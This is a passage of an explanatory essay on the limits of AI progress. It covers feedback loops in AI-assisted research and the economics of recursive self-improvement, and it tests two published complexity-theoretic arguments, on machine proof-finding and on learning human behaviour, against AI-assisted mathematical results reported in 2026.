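Competition can also make a small gain valuable immediately. If a freight company with revenue of €100 million and costs of €97 million uses planning software to cut its costs by two per cent, its profit rises from €3 million to €4.9 million. The company keeps this advantage only until its rivals buy the same software, after which most of the saving goes to customers through lower prices.

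So an agent that is only slightly better at each task may still have a large effect overall, though it won't necessarily win everything. These calculations depend on many repetitions, gains that multiply, or rivals who can't catch up.

### Where a better agent gains little

Some tasks limit how large an advantage can become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a low-level program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency. Nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

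The speedrun may be approaching a limit of this kind too. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 and started them from the record of March 2026, which people had already optimized heavily, and the models contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, based on the common observation that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. If that observation is right, early gains from such agents overstate what they will find later.

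A bottleneck has a similar effect. Suppose training a model requires two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it a thousand times faster cuts the total only to 50.05. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until someone speeds up the other process.

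Hardware can be the bottleneck. There is evidence that past improvements in AI algorithms helped mostly when people also used much more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used for training. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing without more computers to increase T.

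Experiments take time as well. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that an agent needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. An AI in a data centre could therefore automate its own research and still not become superintelligent in most fields. The argument is plausible for medicine or management, where results take months or years, but much less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers immediately.

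### Measuring the feedback in AI research

AI systems now do some AI research, so nobody has to settle these arguments in the abstract. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback from AI capabilities to AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Under their estimates, the feedback loop works as follows.

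1. Researchers make the algorithms one per cent more efficient. Past scores have risen by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grew by a factor of e, and the model treats better algorithms like extra computation. One per cent is therefore worth about 0.065 points.
2. The more capable AI makes research more productive. If each ECI point adds 15 per cent, 0.065 points add about one per cent.
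3. More productive research improves the algorithms further. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the model assumes that one per cent more effort eventually yields one per cent more efficiency.

At 15 per cent per point, each improvement produces another of the same size. Progress speeds up by itself if the figure is higher, and slows down if it is lower unless people add more researchers or computers.

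The actual return seems lower so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or nine per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

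Nine per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments too. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give two to four per cent per point by the same calculation. The calculation also combines one model's score with a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

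But an average can hide a recent increase in the return. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be nine per cent, but the current return would be about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

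Other figures are rising quickly, but most measure activity. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Higher spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

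Cunningham and colleagues also cite two results from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code can just mean longer programs. The second result comes closer to measuring research ability. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models of 2025. But better decisions need not speed up progress proportionally if experiments still take as long.

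Faster AI research might also do little for other work. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including parts of AI research, and much more slowly at everything else. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

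### From feedback to growth rates

Feedback alone doesn't make growth accelerate. Naam points out that Intel has long used its own processors, and tens of thousands of people, to design better ones, yet each doubling of performance has taken roughly the same time. But Intel's employees didn't think faster when the chips improved. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI did all the work. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

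No real process would grow to infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can't do so if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, however large the gain on each trip. Revising the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. According to the paper, growth would plausibly speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

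It also shows why researchers can't tell from current measurements how far an acceleration would go. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the returns at every later level of capability, and researchers can only measure returns at levels already reached. A return of 20 per cent per ECI point next year would be evidence of acceleration at that time, but the return could fall soon afterwards, once the easy improvements were gone or experiments became the bottleneck. A return of nine per cent today could also rise.

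A return below the threshold can still have large consequences. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew further, a decade of progress at the old pace would take only a year.

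## Two published arguments tested: mathematical proof and learning from examples

Two arguments from 2024 are precise enough to test with all seven questions from the second section. The philosophers of mathematics Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo argue that finding proofs will stay hard for machines. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no engineer can feasibly train a machine to behave like a human. Both start from theorems, so the question is whether their conclusions follow from them.

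### Finding proofs as a decision problem

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, update an argument that Michael Rabin made in 1974. Rabin suspected that even short mathematical statements would very often have no proof short enough to find in practice. Dean and Naibo's version has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and computability and complexity theory accurately measure how difficult it is.
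2. By that measure, finding proofs is very hard for a wide range of axioms and rules of logic.
3. If a problem is that hard, no computer that people can build and use will settle arbitrary instances of it.

They conclude that AI will not make open questions substantially easier to settle, but they expect it to become more and more useful for calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures.

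To apply the theorems, they turn mathematics into a single decision problem. Fix a list of axioms Γ, such as those of standard set theory, and the usual rules of logic. The input is a statement φ, and the question is whether φ belongs to the set

PROV = {φ : φ follows from Γ}.

Each open question in mathematics is then one instance of the formal problem. Dean and Naibo argue that the difficulty of this problem roughly reflects the difficulty of mathematicians' work, even though mathematicians write informal proofs rather than long chains of formal steps. Their reason is that finding the idea for a proof is usually harder than formalizing it.

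A simple program can confirm every provable statement. It lists all finite texts in order of length, checks whether each one is a correct proof of φ, and stops when it finds one. If φ has no proof, it runs forever. No program can do better and always answer "yes" or "no", because it could then solve Turing's halting problem:

1. Take any program p, and let φ be the statement "p stops".
2. If p stops, φ has a proof, because a complete record of the run is one.
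3. If p never stops, φ is false and has no proof, assuming the axioms don't prove false statements of this kind.
4. So whoever could decide whether φ is provable could decide whether p stops.

This works for any axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic. Restricting the language makes the problem decidable, but often still very slow.

| Statements about | Difficulty of deciding which are provable |
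|---|---|
| Whole numbers, with addition and multiplication | No algorithm exists |
| Whole numbers, with addition only | More than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n |
| Euclidean geometry | At least 2^(cn) steps for some statements |
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") | More than polynomial time if P ≠ NP |

The bounds in the second and third rows are proven, but only for large enough n, and they contain a constant c. If c were 0.01, the bound in the second row would be four steps for a statement of 100 symbols and about 10^308 steps for one of 1000. The second row leaves out most famous questions about prime numbers, because those questions involve multiplication.

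A question closer to what mathematicians want answered is whether φ has a proof of at most m symbols. This is decidable, because there are only finitely many candidates, and it is NP-complete if we count m as part of the input size. For proofs short enough to write down, the argument therefore depends on P ≠ NP and on the difficulty of the statements people actually want to prove.

### Three successes before 2024

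Dean and Naibo know that even if a type of problem is hard in general, a particular question of that type may not be. They say it would matter a great deal if computers had already settled a longstanding open question, and they examine three cases where computers settled lesser-known ones.

The first is the Robbins problem, which asks whether three particular equations are enough to derive all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". A mathematician had shown that it would be enough to prove that some x and y exist for which "x or y" equals x. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP found such an x and y, with a 13-line derivation. After weeks of failed runs with other settings, the successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite an equation.

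The second case concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². Can you colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple has a single colour? Let the variable x₃ be true if 3 is red, and so on. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
- not-x₃ or not-x₄ or not-x₅

In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues gave such formulas to a SAT solver. It found a colouring for n = 7,824 and proved that none exists for n = 7,825. The second formula had 3,745 variables, which allow about 10^1127 assignments. The solver took about four years of processor time, and the proof filled 200 terabytes.

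In the third case, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to find a larger cap set. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line (counting in remainders after division by 3). When each point has eight coordinates, the largest known cap set had been 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

1. The language model writes a short function that gives every point a priority.
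2. A fixed program goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line.
3. The size of the resulting cap set is the function's score.
4. The system shows the model two high-scoring functions and has it write another.

This took about 2.5 million rounds, whereas the number of possible sets of points is about 10^1975.

Dean and Naibo draw two conclusions from these cases. First, all three methods are refined versions of brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them, using little or no knowledge of the subject. Second, each statement could be settled by finding one object with a property that a program can check. Logicians write such statements as "there is an x such that…" and regard them as having low logical complexity.

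The Riemann hypothesis has a different form. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and it gives the location of the points where this function equals zero. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement about whole numbers. For every n ≥ 1,

sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + e^H · ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A computer can check one number after another, and a single failure would refute the hypothesis. But no amount of checking would prove it, because there are always more numbers. Dean and Naibo infer that brute force can't directly prove such statements, and that many famous questions may stay out of reach of automated methods. Even if a computer eventually settles one, they wrote, that might be a long way off.

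### The results of autumn 2026

Dean and Naibo's examples of major open questions include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Within about two years of their paper, AI companies had announced solutions to both.

OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) describes the second result as a proof about a variation of the problem. Both reports present it as an announcement, so it is safer to treat it as a claim specialists still have to assess.

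On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. The same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from one edge of the region where they can lie. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see that proved in his lifetime.

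A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November, when Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, which he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the proof was certified by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that develop Lean and its mathematics library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Other tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

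These checks are strong evidence that the proof is correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a generalized version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these two problems, had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so neither prize can be awarded before late 2028.

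### Whether the new proofs were brute force

A blind search can't have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if each of the 17 million lines had allowed only two choices, there would have been more than 10^5,000,000 candidates. Techno-Science reports that the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search towards certain approaches and Claude proposing and developing the arguments.

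There was probably a lot of trial and error too, with Lean rejecting the failures. If that counts as brute force, so does much of what human mathematicians do. Dean and Naibo use the term loosely for FunSearch, which succeeded after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A method that needs so few attempts depends on good guesses, and calling it "brute force" is no reason to think its guesses will be worse for famous problems. Dean and Naibo come close to this point at the end of their paper, where they ask why such limited searches succeeded and whether it was just luck.

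They also contrast brute force with inventing new theories or borrowing ideas from distant fields, which is how people have usually settled major questions. Understanding AI recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If he was right, the proof contains one of these, but nobody can confirm this until mathematicians have extracted the main ideas from the code.

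Logical form also turned out to be a poor guide. Finding one number can't prove a statement about every number, but a proof of such a statement is a finite object that a program can check. "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof" therefore has the simple form, even though the hypothesis does not. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this, and answer that automated provers would face considerable challenges with more complex statements. That reasonably described the provers of 2024, but it didn't follow from any theorem.

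The October bound on matrix multiplication, whose proof several groups have since rewritten and simplified, is another counterexample. To prove that the exponent is at most 2.25, you must show that for every γ > 0 there is a grid size v at which fewer than v^(2.25+γ) multiplications are enough. A search could establish this for one value of γ, but not for all of them. The statement has the form "for every… there is…", which is more complex than the form of the Riemann hypothesis.

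### What survives of Dean and Naibo's argument

The theorem about PROV still holds. No program, however intelligent its designer, can correctly decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A superintelligence would fail on infinitely many statements, and so would any team of people and machines.

But the forecast was about the questions that mathematicians care about. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that these might be easier than arbitrary statements, and that nobody has a theory of how difficult "naturally occurring" questions are. The argument fails at Premise 1, which nevertheless treats the general problem as an accurate measure of that difficulty. Mathematicians choose questions that connect to other parts of mathematics, and these connections, which an arbitrary statement about an arbitrary program usually lacks, may be what makes a proof possible.

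The Riemann hypothesis also shows that a problem's reputation can be a misleading guide to the resources it needs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to tackle it, but Alpöge and Claude needed six weeks and existing computers.

But solving a few famous problems doesn't imply that AI can solve all the others. As with attacks on ciphers, outsiders rarely learn how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. Understanding AI also suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not generalize far beyond mathematics and programming. Since Alpöge chose the approach, the proof is stronger evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together than of what an AI can do alone.

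### Learning to behave like a human

The second argument is about building a human-like mind from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation. But they argue that engineers could never find the right program by machine learning without an astronomical amount of time or data. They are arguing against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and will arrive soon.

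They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She has perfect records of what people do in different situations. Each record is a pair (s, b) drawn from a distribution 𝒟, where s describes a situation in n bits and b is something a person did in it. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

- **Given:** a size limit K and a way to draw samples from 𝒟.
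- **Task:** find a program A, of length at most K, such that the probability that A(s) is in B_s is at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often a random guess would look human. The extra amount ε(n) can be very small, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large. If ten of 1000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

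These generous conditions are meant to strengthen the result. The reasoning is that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. You also know that one of two things is true:

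- Some fast program of length at most k always predicts y from x.
- No program of length at most k predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

The problem is to tell whether the data came from a short program or is random. This is difficult because data from a short program can look completely random, as the output of a good cipher does. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard.

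Now suppose that some fast learning method solved AI-by-Learning. It could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method on samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If it clearly beats a coin toss, the first case is true. Otherwise, the second is.

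In the first case, a good program exists, so the method will probably find one that beats chance. In the second, no program beats chance. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which most theorists believe is impossible. That belief is a standard assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. They add that building one mental capacity at a time wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly combine the parts would have solved the whole problem.

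### Guerzhoy's reply

The weakness is in step 1 of the reduction, which takes its samples from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Those samples need not have anything to do with people, so the proof requires a learning method that works for every distribution a fast program can sample from. Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works for human behaviour.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that 𝒟 stands for human behaviour in the informal part of the paper he criticizes, but for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn everything that a short program can generate. Theorists have known results of this kind since the 1980s.

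Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If you replace "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs", the proof still works and seems to show that no machine can learn to label them. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The argument would even apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than some average value, which is trivial to learn. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two literals per clause, which would make it easy to solve.

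Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at contain objects made of parts. A learning method's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others, and this bias can suit the structure in human behaviour. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to images.

The gap is easy to see because van Rooij and colleagues set a low standard for Dr. Ingenia. Suppose the task is to continue a sentence with one of 50,000 words. A program that always answers "the" is right about 5 per cent of the time, while a random guess is right about 0.002 per cent of the time. The program beats chance by a wide margin, however long the sentence gets. If even this program meets the standard on real human data, the hardness in the theorem must come from distributions unlike human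 language. A proof that demanded a much closer match to human behaviour would have to show that such a match is hard to achieve for human data in particular.

Guerzhoy considers several ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to point to a part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. For instance, people can encrypt text with pen and paper, and a machine can't predict the result without the secret key. But a person without the key couldn't predict it either, so the example is weak evidence that machines can't become human-like. If the data included the person's intermediate steps, learning the procedure might also become easy.

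According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij herself have stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. This is the closest the exchange comes to an answer, but he doesn't find it sufficient. The restriction excludes some very strange distributions but still allows countless others that no human would produce. He also rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make her task easier, but handling arbitrary distributions makes it harder.

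Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. It does not show that machines can learn to behave like people, and he says so. Perhaps nobody will ever find a suitable inductive bias. But children learn much of human behaviour from examples, so at least one kind of learner has such a bias. Evolution took a very long time to produce it, and the theorem doesn't establish whether engineers can find another faster.

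Even a correct proof would have little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible, because a machine can surpass people without resembling them, as Go programs do. A system that fails every careful test of human-likeness could still prove theorems or design chips better than anyone alive.

### How the two arguments do on the seven questions

| Question | Dean and Naibo | van Rooij and colleagues |
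|---|---|---|
| How long does it take at real sizes? | Fails: the theorems give no minimum time for any particular open question | Fails: NP-hardness gives no minimum time for situations of a given size |
| Is the hardness proved? | Passes for PROV; for proofs of limited length, it depends on P ≠ NP | Passes for arbitrary distributions, given a standard conjecture; unproved for human behaviour |
| Are real instances as hard as the worst case? | Fails: AI has helped to settle at least one of the famous questions | Fails: human behaviour has structure that the proof ignores |
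| Would an approximate answer or a different problem do? | Partly passes: a proof must be correct, but a weaker theorem can still be valuable | Passes on approximation, but fails on changing the problem, because a capable machine need not be human-like |
| Does the agent have to solve the hard problem? | Fails: mathematicians need answers to chosen questions, not to all of them | Fails: no one needs a method that learns every distribution |
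| How far ahead must it predict? | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| What is a small advantage worth? | Not addressed: many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so one proof can settle many questions | Not addressed: the theorem is about resembling people, not outperforming them |
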